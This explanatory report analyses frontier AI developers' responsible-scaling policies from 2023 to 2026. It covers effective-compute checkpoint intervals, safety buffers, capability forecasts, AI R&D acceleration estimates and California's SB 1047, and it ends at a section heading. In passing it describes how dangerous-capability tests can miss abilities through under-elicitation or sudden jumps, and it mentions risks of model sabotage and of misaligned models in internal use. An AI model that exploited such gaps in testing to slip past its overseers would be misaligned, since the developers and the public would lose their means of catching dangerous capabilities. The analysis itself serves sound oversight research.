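Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how fast its models are improving. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so the two indexes are not directly comparable.

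Anthropic plots the index over time and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. It then divides the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. A result of 2 means progress has become twice as fast. Because k cancels out in the division, uncertainty about k doesn't affect the ratio.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used eight models to estimate the earlier trend at 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, while Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend on Epoch AI's index. Whether a model appears to show an acceleration can therefore depend on the index used.

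The ratio rose over the autumn of 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimate in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card as at least 1.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 1.7 for the Haiku 5.5 card. In November, METR published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic that put the ratio at 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This was higher than the Haiku figure because METR included new, unreleased models. An outsider who tested only public models would have missed this part of the trend.

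The interval includes 2, the ratio in Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic had earlier judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the METR results show that the company has now crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

The ratio also depends heavily on the analysis. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look faster.

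Fitting two lines can also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data. It detected a real doubling of progress within two to three months under moderate noise, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when there was none. They recommend using it to decide what to investigate further. Anthropic's index has more data, so its rate of false alarms may differ.

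Anthropic gave METR data on its training compute and on the efficiency of its pre-training and reinforcement learning methods, the kinds of data an auditor would need to estimate effective compute more directly. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't repeat the analysis.

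## How far apart to place the checkpoints

A checkpoint rule depends on the checkpoint interval and the safety buffer, both measured in effective compute. The buffer is how far below the level of real concern the tests begin to give warning. In 2023, Anthropic chose a fourfold interval and aimed for a sixfold buffer so that it could safely keep training while the tests ran.

### The worst case

The rule has to work even if a model passes the warning level just after a round of tests. Suppose a developer tests a model that falls barely short of that level, and counts its effective compute as 1:

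| Effective compute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer tests the model and gets no warning |
| Slightly over 1 | The model passes the warning level, but nobody is testing it |
| 4 | The next round of tests begins and gives the warning |
| 6 | The model reaches the level of concern |

When the warning comes, effective compute can grow by a factor of only 1.5 before the model reaches the level of concern. This slack is the buffer (6) divided by the interval (4). Most cases would leave more slack. For example, if the model passed the warning level at 2, it would reach the level of concern at 12, so the tests at 4 would leave a slack of 3.

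Google's first framework, from 2024, used a factor of six for both the interval and the buffer. In the worst case, this leaves no slack, because the model would reach the critical level just as the next tests were due. Google treated the sixfold buffer as a minimum, since it wanted tests it was confident a model would pass before coming within sixfold of that level. OpenAI's 2023 rule set a twofold interval but no buffer, so nobody can calculate its slack.

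### Comparing intervals of 2x, 4x and 6x

With a sixfold buffer, the three intervals compare as follows. The times assume that effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example.

| Interval | Rounds of tests before the end of a tenfold scale-up | Time between rounds | Slack in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3 (at 2, 4 and 8) | 3.8 months | 3x, or 6 months |
| 4x | 1 (at 4) | 7.6 months | 1.5x, or 2.2 months |
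| 6x | 1 (at 6) | 9.8 months | none |

Frequent testing takes a lot of staff time but relatively little money. For its 2023 tests of whether a model could act on its own, Anthropic planned to spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt at a task. Ten attempts at each of five tasks would cost up to about $50,000, a small fraction of the cost of a large training run. But staff also have to fine-tune the model for the tests and read through its failed attempts to see whether it lacked the ability or the setup was at fault. If a round of testing takes a month, the team would spend about a quarter of its time on testing if it tested at every twofold increase in effective compute, an eighth at every fourfold increase, and a tenth at every sixfold increase.

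Testing more often can also make each test worse. Anthropic reported in 2024 that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. Testers who run out of time are more likely to miss an ability than to find one that isn't there, so several hurried rounds may give less protection than one careful one.

Developers can avoid some of this work by testing in stages. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to start with a simple multiple-choice test and run a thorough evaluation only if the model did well. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "scalable evaluations to support more frequent testing" among the changes. Staged testing works as long as every model with the dangerous ability does well on the first test.

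### Early-warning evaluations

An early-warning evaluation is a test that a model should pass well before it reaches the capability threshold, so the test has to be easier than the dangerous task.

One of Anthropic's five example tasks from 2023 was to write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, for a small network with almost no defences. Each task would take an expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher. (A model with a 10% chance on each try would pass about 65% of the time.) Anthropic set the warning level at passing at least half the tasks to create the buffer, but it published no measurement showing that a model at that level was sixfold below the level of concern.

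The policy was also unclear about what the 50% mark meant. It called these tasks warning signs but also defined the dangerous level as 50% success on them, which would leave no buffer. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee said the company often called the warning score a "yellow line" and the real threshold a "red line". Past the yellow line, Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had the dangerous ability. Other commenters found the original wording confusing, and one concluded that the threshold referred to a broader range of tasks than the five examples.

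### What has to be true for the rule to work

The calculations of intervals and buffers depend on five assumptions. Each is open to a serious objection, and the developers' policies address some objections better than others.

Capability rises with effective compute, but a model could become much more dangerous in one subject while its average effective compute hardly changes, as in the earlier example of code and biology. Anthropic's 2024 policy lets the executive in charge of it order a full assessment at any time, but someone has to suspect a problem first.

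**The buffer assumes a limit on how much a model can improve between checkpoints.** In the invented hacking example, with a fitted slope of 0.8 and a level of concern of 50%, a sixfold buffer puts the warning level at 35%. But the true slope could be as high as 1.2. A model would then need only 3.3 times the compute to go from 35% to 50%, so it could reach the level of concern before the next fourfold checkpoint. A sudden jump in ability would be even worse. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi similarly objects that learning from step-by-step releases may fail to show what is coming in exactly the most dangerous cases, where something discontinuous happens.

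The policies address this with smaller steps near a threshold. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher risk levels might call for a twofold interval or a larger buffer. Its 2024 policy allowed the company to limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold. These measures help when capabilities rise steeply, but they can't guarantee that a jump will be small. If a model had already passed the next risk level during training, the 2023 policy required Anthropic to lock down access to the weights immediately, consider deleting them, and then revise the policy. This would limit the damage if the checkpoint rule failed.

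Developers have to assume that a half-trained model shows what the finished one will do, because a large run can pass a checkpoint before training ends. Anthropic acknowledged that a model tested in the middle of training has not yet gone through all its fine-tuning, and that its performance may not improve steadily with compute. Developers also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss, so a half-trained model tends to do worse than a finished model that used the same compute.

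Anthropic promised to fine-tune half-trained models before testing them, and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining difference. It also suggested making the tasks easier for these models, or eventually giving them the full fine-tuning, which would make the test more realistic but slower and more expensive. The 2024 policy added a simpler check for cases where an earlier model had already required stronger security. If a new model matched that model's effective compute during pre-training, Anthropic would pause until the stronger security was in place. This check avoids testing a half-trained model for the dangerous ability itself, but it can't help with the first model to cross a threshold.

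Spacing checkpoints by effective compute assumes that elicitation stays constant between them. A better prompt or agent program may let a model pass a test that it failed a month earlier. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in earlier evaluations, but said the risk of crossing the thresholds was still low because the models were far enough below them. That argument holds only while models remain far below the thresholds.

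Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for some later improvement by counting abilities that someone could bring out with post-training costing less than 1% of the total training cost. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic instead assessed whether a model could reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. OpenAI gave an example of such an advance in 2023. If a much better prompting technique led to a forecast that the next model would reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, OpenAI would not continue training that model until it had sufficient safeguards, even though no model had yet reached that level.

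**Testing needs to finish before the slack runs out.** A slack of 1.5x lasts about 2.2 months at ninefold yearly growth, but it can run out much sooner during a single large run. Suppose a 90-day run takes effective compute to ten times that of the last tested model, rising by the same amount each day. It reaches four times that model's level on day 36 and six times on day 54, so the 1.5x slack between them leaves only 18 days for testing. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a round of tests and the decision that follows should ideally take about a month. With a twofold interval, tests would start on day 18, but the next round would be due on day 36, before the first had finished.

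The developer can solve this by pausing the run, but must then leave expensive chips idle or move them to other work. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. Delaying a run is probably easier than stopping it halfway.

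### Calendar checkpoints

Anthropic in 2023 and Google in 2024 both planned tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning, in addition to tests based on effective compute. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), company policies now typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment, and after deployment.

If effective compute grows steadily at ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, so a calendar checkpoint at three or six months would always come first. The limit on effective compute matters mainly during a large training run, when growth that normally takes a year can happen in weeks.

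Gains from post-training can also add to growth in effective compute. Anthropic informally estimates these gains at threefold a year, or about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. Suppose a model is just short of both a fourfold increase in effective compute and the next calendar checkpoint. Its total improvement since the last tests would be equivalent to about 5.3x with a three-month limit, which is within a sixfold buffer, but about 6.9x with a six-month limit, which exceeds it. Anthropic moved to six months in the same revision that dropped the fixed sixfold buffer, so the longer schedule did not violate that commitment, but it required a larger buffer.

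Critics also objected to the wording of the new schedule. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* points out that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and argues that it should firmly commit to a full assessment at least every six months. The Anthropic employee, replying to the same criticism elsewhere, said the policy already meant this. Another commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* thought the revision was meant to set when tests must start rather than when they must finish. If so, and a round takes a month, up to seven months could pass between the end of one round and the end of the next.

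### METR's sample policy

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are still well behind the most capable ones. It first requires models to score below set limits on benchmarks that are inexpensive to run, with the limits based on the leading models of early 2024. The developer also fits scaling laws to forecast the training compute at which its models would exceed those limits, and discusses the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months. This gives the developer warning before a model reaches a limit. These lighter requirements do not cover models specially trained on chemical or biological data, whose general scores could understate their danger.

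Once a model exceeds any of the limits, the developer must run full evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Before each scale-up, it must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the next model will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. In the safety case, which a third party must approve, the developer states how much further scaling would be safe. If the evidence supports only a twofold increase, the developer must stop there. The developer must also halt development if, within four weeks of starting the evaluations, it can't confirm that its security matches the model's abilities.

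This makes the forecast part of the decision, so its errors matter more. A safety case based on small runs might need a margin far larger than sixfold, such as the 40-fold margin in the hacking example. METR cautions that the stricter half of the template may not be adequate for companies developing the most advanced models.

### What would justify a sixfold buffer

A buffer has to cover growth in effective compute both before the next tests and while they run. If models are tested at every fourfold increase, testing takes a month, and effective compute grows ninefold a year, the total growth is 4 × 1.2, or 4.8x. A sixfold buffer then leaves a margin of 1.25x for everything else. In the previous section, an error of 0.01 nats in the loss changed the estimate of effective compute by a factor of 1.4, which would already exceed that margin.

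A threefold buffer with a twofold interval leaves the same factor of 1.25. This combination would be reasonable for a developer that could measure effective compute very accurately and show that better elicitation hardly improved its test scores. A 20-fold buffer with a fourfold interval leaves a factor of about 4.2. That would cover the 1.4x measurement error and a threefold gain from post-training, but not the gains above fivefold that Davidson and colleagues found for most of the techniques they surveyed.

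A larger buffer also means more false alarms and earlier restrictions. At ninefold yearly growth, a warning 20-fold below the level of concern comes about 16 months ahead, compared with 10 months for a sixfold buffer and 6 for a threefold one. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company could write new tests and continue training if a test gave a warning but closer analysis showed that the model was still far from the level of concern.

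Developers also need evidence that their warning tests are sixfold below the level of concern, which they could collect by studying harmless abilities that models already have. For each ability, they would record the effective compute at which models first passed an easier test and at which they first managed the full task. If nearly all the gaps were larger than sixfold, including those for abilities that appeared suddenly, the choice of six would have some support. If many were closer to threefold, developers would need easier warning tests. The fine-tuning experiments by Snell and colleagues are discouraging, because the warning they provided covered only a 1.9- to 4.3-fold increase in compute.

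METR's template would let outsiders check part of this. It asks developers to publish the scores below which they are confident a model is safe, and the scores they would expect from a model at the dangerous threshold. Anyone with a curve relating those scores to effective compute could then estimate the buffer. Anthropic concluded in 2024 that the science of evaluations was not yet mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. It kept the fourfold interval anyway, although the safety of that interval depends on the size of the buffer.

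## What developers did with forecasts and checkpoints, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each initially planned to repeat their tests whenever effective compute grew by a fixed factor, but all three later dropped the fixed factor.

| Developer | First rule | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test at every fourfold increase and every three months (2023) | Test at every fourfold increase or six months (2024), then publish a report every three to six months (2026) |
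| OpenAI | Test at every twofold increase (2023) | More frequent, partly automated tests, with no fixed factor (2025) |
| Google | Aim to test at every sixfold increase and every three months (2024) | Test "regularly" (2025) |

### Anthropic's first promises

In 2023, Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required tighter security and stricter controls on use than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model outgrew the security measures in place. It classed Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2 and said it didn't know how much more scaling would create a significant risk of catastrophe. It thought the next generation of models might reach ASL-3, and gave this as its reason for testing periodically.

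Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, including how likely the model was to reach the next ASL. It described these forecasts as "not hard commitments" and meant them only to inform people such as its executives and board. If staff had put the chance of reaching ASL-3 at 60%, Anthropic could still have started the run, and only a test result would have obliged it to pause. Anthropic promised to publish its test results where possible but not its forecasts, which were internal, so outsiders could not compare the forecasts with the finished models.

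When Anthropic presented the policy at the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, it named the safety levels and testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve" as the two major components and did not include forecasts among them.

### The 2024 compliance review

In October 2024, Anthropic published a new version of the policy along with a review of how well it had followed the old one. It reported four shortfalls:

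- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the example tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, which it did not name, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

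The delay was harmless, and Anthropic said its teams had used the three days to improve their elicitation. The missing elicitation was more serious, because Davidson and colleagues had estimated that step-by-step reasoning alone improved results on many benchmarks by as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute, which exceeds the whole sixfold buffer. A model tested without it could therefore have looked safely below the warning level when it wasn't.

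The fourth shortfall affected the whole scheme, because testing at fourfold intervals is safe only if the buffer is larger than fourfold. Anthropic said it could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This defence relies on a forecast that the next dangerous ability will also emerge smoothly, and many abilities have not.

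Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way to track whether it was following them.

### Fourfold or six months

Under the new version, which Anthropic kept largely unchanged in 2025, testing had two stages. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully tested, meaning that it used at least four times as much effective compute or that six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. If neither condition was met, the policy required no further tests.

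If a full assessment was due, Anthropic had to forecast how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve before the next assessment, and how the model would then score on the same tasks. It called these forecasts informal and hoped to make them reliable enough to use in judgements about risk.

Unlike the forecast promised in 2023, this one was made after testing instead of before training, and it usually had to cover only about the next six months. It also had more influence, because Anthropic needed it, along with an analysis of possible threats, the tests themselves and proper elicitation, to conclude that a model was far enough below a threshold. Staff could easily check the forecast by running the same tasks again at the next assessment.

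In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It considered this needlessly complicated because dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Two months later, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how it made the decision. Staff tested several copies saved at different points in training, including some that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Some copies did better on biology and others on hacking or autonomous work, so testing only one could have missed an ability that another had. Anthropic therefore included every copy's scores in the report its executives used to make the decision.

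Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, although it had not established that the model had done so. Anthropic had some warning, because its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved in every domain and had given people some help in trials on related tasks. But it based the decision on its tests of the new models and on trends during their training. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the old safeguards.

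### Criticism of the 2024 version

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, criticised the new version in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. He objected to the loose word "routinely". He also worried that, once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, a company could release a model without testing it because it had tested an earlier one within the last six months and found it outside the buffer. He preferred testing the final model before release, but conceded that this delays the release and tempts companies to rush.

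Stein-Perlman also disputed Anthropic's claim that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models' capabilities. He quoted its report on Claude 3 Opus, in which testers expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" what the model could do. He and an Anthropic employee who defended the company agreed that the model was too far below the thresholds for this to matter, so the dispute was mainly about how Anthropic had described its tests.

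Stein-Perlman had a more basic objection to who makes the decisions. He wanted a policy that would be safe even if a company that dismissed the risks adopted it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a model is far enough below a threshold. He proposed strong outside auditing instead. An Anthropic employee answered that no outside organisation could yet do such an audit. Someone from METR replied that METR's capacity was limited, but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

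One of Stein-Perlman's accusations, that Anthropic had misdescribed its own threshold for autonomous abilities, was wrong, and he withdrew it after another reader compared the documents line by line. But if someone who followed these policies closely could misread what counted as crossing the threshold, the public had little chance of checking whether Anthropic had crossed it.

A critic at SaferAI, another organisation that assesses these policies, called the new version weaker and vaguer than the old one. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer, but came to accept the vagueness about security measures because nobody yet knew which would work best.

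### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

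Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy had specified the safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not meet them. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

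The fourfold trigger is gone. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In between, it must publish a separate analysis in two cases:

- when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, through misalignment or automated research

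The policy gives no number for "significantly". It sets dates for publishing, whereas the 2023 version set dates for testing, even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic may still test its models during training, as it did with Opus 4, but the policy no longer limits how far a model may grow between tests.

More than six months can also pass between a model's release and its first appearance in a Risk Report. A Risk Report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published one on 1 January that covered models up to 2 December, a model released on 3 December might not appear in a Risk Report until 1 July, almost seven months later. The model would normally have its own system card in the meantime, and a separate analysis would be due if it were significantly more capable.

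Anthropic no longer promises to forecast a model's capabilities, either before training or after testing, but other parts of its policy still depend on forecasts. One threshold concerns whether Anthropic observes "or expect[s]" a doubling in the rate of AI progress because of automated research. Expectation matters because a developer that waits to see a full year of doubled progress will find out late. Stein-Perlman had pointed out, about a similar threshold from 2024, that progress would be even faster by then. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

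Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses this threshold and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay lasts only until the risk is contained or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. To apply this rule, Anthropic has to forecast the capabilities of other companies' models, which is harder than forecasting its own because it doesn't know their recipes or the results of their small training runs.

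Other parts of the new policy are stronger. The 2023 forecasts were internal, while the Risk Reports are public, apart from redactions, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That reviewer could easily confirm a missed six-month deadline, but would find it much harder to show that Anthropic was wrong to decide that a model was not "significantly" more capable.

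### Did Anthropic break a promise?

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He still gave the company credit for announcing the change openly and in advance.

An Anthropic employee had expected such criticism. Writing in a personal capacity on the day the new policy came out, the employee pointed out that the company had always been free to revise its policy and had said so, but conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment. Some readers replied that people had routinely described the policy to them as binding. Another thought the old commitments had been confused from the start and welcomed the correction.

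The wording of the earlier versions supports both sides. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval, but it expected most changes to be small. Its example of a reason for substantial loosening was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. The 2024 version was more permissive. According to a footnote quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. By 2026, Anthropic considered the mere likelihood of such a situation enough reason to reshape the whole policy. Anthropic therefore followed the formal rules for revision, but someone who read only the 2023 text would not have expected this change.

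### OpenAI's twofold rule

OpenAI gave forecasts more prominence from the start. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that the company would measure risks and forecast how they would develop. That December, OpenAI published its framework, which it described as a set of processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks.

OpenAI required safeguards when a model reached a certain risk level or when the company forecast that it would. In principle, a forecast alone could stop a training run, so the company would not learn of a risk too late. This rule also gave OpenAI a reason to avoid alarming forecasts, and outsiders could not check whether its forecasts were honest.

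In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule of re-evaluating models at every doubling of effective compute, noting that reasoning methods now let it improve models without major new training runs. It planned to test more often with a growing set of automated evaluations, and to check separately that these measured the right things. This could be an improvement, because automated tests can cover updates too small to double effective compute. But OpenAI promised only "more frequent" testing and gave no deadline, so outsiders cannot tell when it has missed a test.

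OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised that April, gives another reason for the update. Until then, OpenAI had been confident that its models were safe to release based on their limited capabilities alone. Stronger models would need safeguards, which take more planning and coordination. If a safeguard takes months to build, work on it has to start before tests show that it is needed, so early warning becomes more valuable.

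Like Anthropic, OpenAI allowed for competition in setting its requirements. It said it might adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess whether it meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman found the 2025 version better organised than the first and praised it for covering the risk that a misaligned model might cause harm while in use inside the company. But OpenAI did not say how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked, so he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He also worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity.

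OpenAI later reintroduced compute thresholds into its policies because of the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act and depends on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. These thresholds are fixed amounts of training compute, so they determine which models the rules cover, not how much a model may grow between tests.

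### What happened with Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September it confirmed that the model had. It based both statements on tests of a model that already existed.

Under the 2023 framework, a forecast that Astra would reach Critical should have led OpenAI to prepare safeguards before the model got there. Such a forecast would have been plausible, since OpenAI's earlier models were already at High, one level below. OpenAI may have made one privately, but it paused work on Astra that August because of test results. By then, the model was already capable enough to raise the concern.

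OpenAI decided that month to hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. This was in effect a checkpoint, but the company chose its timing during the crisis instead of setting it beforehand.

In their most serious decisions, OpenAI and Anthropic both acted when they could no longer rule out a danger, without waiting for proof of it. This works something like a buffer, because doubt usually comes before certainty, but nobody knows how large the buffer is. If models can easily fail the tests for reasons unrelated to danger, such as poor elicitation, a company may believe it can rule out a threshold until the model is very close to it or past it.

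### Google and other developers

Google had described testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute only as an aim. Its 2025 framework dropped the multiple and promised to test its most powerful models "regularly". That could mean every month or every year, so outsiders cannot check whether Google is keeping the promise. Google issued a further version of the framework, 3.1, in April 2026.

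Other companies mostly tie their tests to stages of a model's life cycle, according to METR's comparison of their policies. METR's own template for developers behind the frontier still uses the fourfold multiple.

### Why the fixed multiples disappeared

The developers gave different reasons for different changes, and some of these are more convincing than others.

Anthropic said it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because frequent deadlines had led to worse tests. This is plausible, since its teams improved their elicitation in just three extra days. But it can't explain why Anthropic later dropped the fourfold compute trigger, which it kept in the same revision that lengthened the interval.

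The best-supported reason is that nobody could measure the quantities the rules depended on. Anthropic admitted in its review that it could not predict the buffer with confidence, and the admission is more credible because it was embarrassing. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic also called measuring effective compute an open research question. The estimates of algorithmic progress and the wide prediction intervals in earlier sections also support this explanation.

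OpenAI's argument about reasoning methods is a good reason to add another trigger but a weaker reason to remove the old one, because a developer can use both, as Anthropic did with its fourfold and six-month limits.

The main reason Anthropic gave for its 2026 rewrite was competition, which explains why it no longer promises to pause on its own. Competition explains the loss of the fourfold trigger less well, because testing a model is a much smaller burden than pausing its development. The two changes may be connected, since the exact date of a test matters less once a bad result no longer leads automatically to a pause, but Anthropic did not make this argument.

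A more cynical explanation is that companies prefer rules they can't visibly break. The public could learn that Anthropic's tests were three days late only because the rule specified three months, and Anthropic responded to its shortfalls by asking for more flexibility. On the other hand, it disclosed those shortfalls voluntarily, and its later policy requires more publication and outside review than its first. Whatever the motive, the change made violations harder to detect.

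The multiples may also have seemed redundant, because a company that releases a new model every few months and tests several copies of each during training will usually test more often than a fourfold rule requires. But the rule mattered most for exceptionally large runs, and none of the three companies now publishes a limit on how far such a run may go before the next test.

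## Laws that rest on a judgement made before training

The three developers revised their own policies when the checkpoint rules proved hard to follow. A legislature can't revise a law as quickly, so it has to consider in advance what happens if a forecast is wrong. The consequences depend on how the law uses the forecast. The law could use it to impose duties on a developer early, to exempt the developer from duties, or to determine whether a training run may start.

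| Use of the forecast | If the forecast is too high | If the forecast is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Impose duties early | The developer pays for safeguards it didn't need | The public goes without early protection, as it would without the law |
| Exempt the developer | The developer carries duties that a better forecast would have lifted | The public loses protection against a dangerous model |
| Permit a run | The developer loses the run, and its customers lose the model | The developer legally trains a dangerous model |

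The same forecast can be good enough for one use and not for another. In the invented hacking example, the model had a forecast score of 27% and about a 5% chance of reaching the 50% level of concern. That chance is high enough to justify having stronger security ready by the end of training, since unneeded preparation only wastes some work, but too high to justify waiving security altogether. Heim and Koessler accept early precautions based on compute alone, provided that developers can later drop any that prove unnecessary.

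A Californian bill from 2024, SB 1047, originally contained all three uses.

### SB 1047 as introduced

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, on 7 February 2024. It applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and those that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks.

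The second half of that definition is close to a threshold in effective compute, with 2024 methods as the reference. To apply it, a developer had to estimate how a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would score, then forecast its own model's score. The first estimate was hard to check because, according to Wiener, the largest models at the time had used only about 10^25 operations.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made one of these harms significantly easier to cause:

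- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, so the developer had to predict what other people could add as well as the result of its own training. It also had to allow a "reasonable margin for safety", but the bill didn't specify how large.

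As a shortcut, the bill let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a comparison model. The comparison model could be one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or one that already had a positive determination. The developer then had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

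*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, explains the attraction. Only the few developers with the strongest models would have to argue from scratch that their models were safe. Everyone else could point to a stronger model that had already been cleared. This also makes forecasting easier, since a developer that uses the cleared model's recipe with half the compute can be fairly sure its own model will be weaker, even if it can't predict the exact score.

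The word "all" made the condition hard to meet, though, even for a weaker model. Suppose a new model has a 95% chance of scoring lower than the comparison model on any one benchmark. With 20 benchmarks and independent errors, it has only a 36% chance of scoring lower on every one. The supporter wanted to relax the condition for the same reason. Errors could also spread. If the first developer wrongly cleared its model, others could rely on that model to clear theirs. And a model trained mainly on biology might score lower on every general benchmark but be more dangerous than the comparison model.

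A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, but it first had to protect the weights, make sure it could shut down every copy, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to name tests and the results that would rule out a hazardous capability. The developer could not start the run if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use such a capability to cause one of the listed harms. This is the third use of a forecast, because the judgement determined whether the run was legal.

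After training, the developer had to test the model. If the results were good enough, the developer could make the positive determination then and avoid the remaining duties.

### When the finished model proved the judgement wrong

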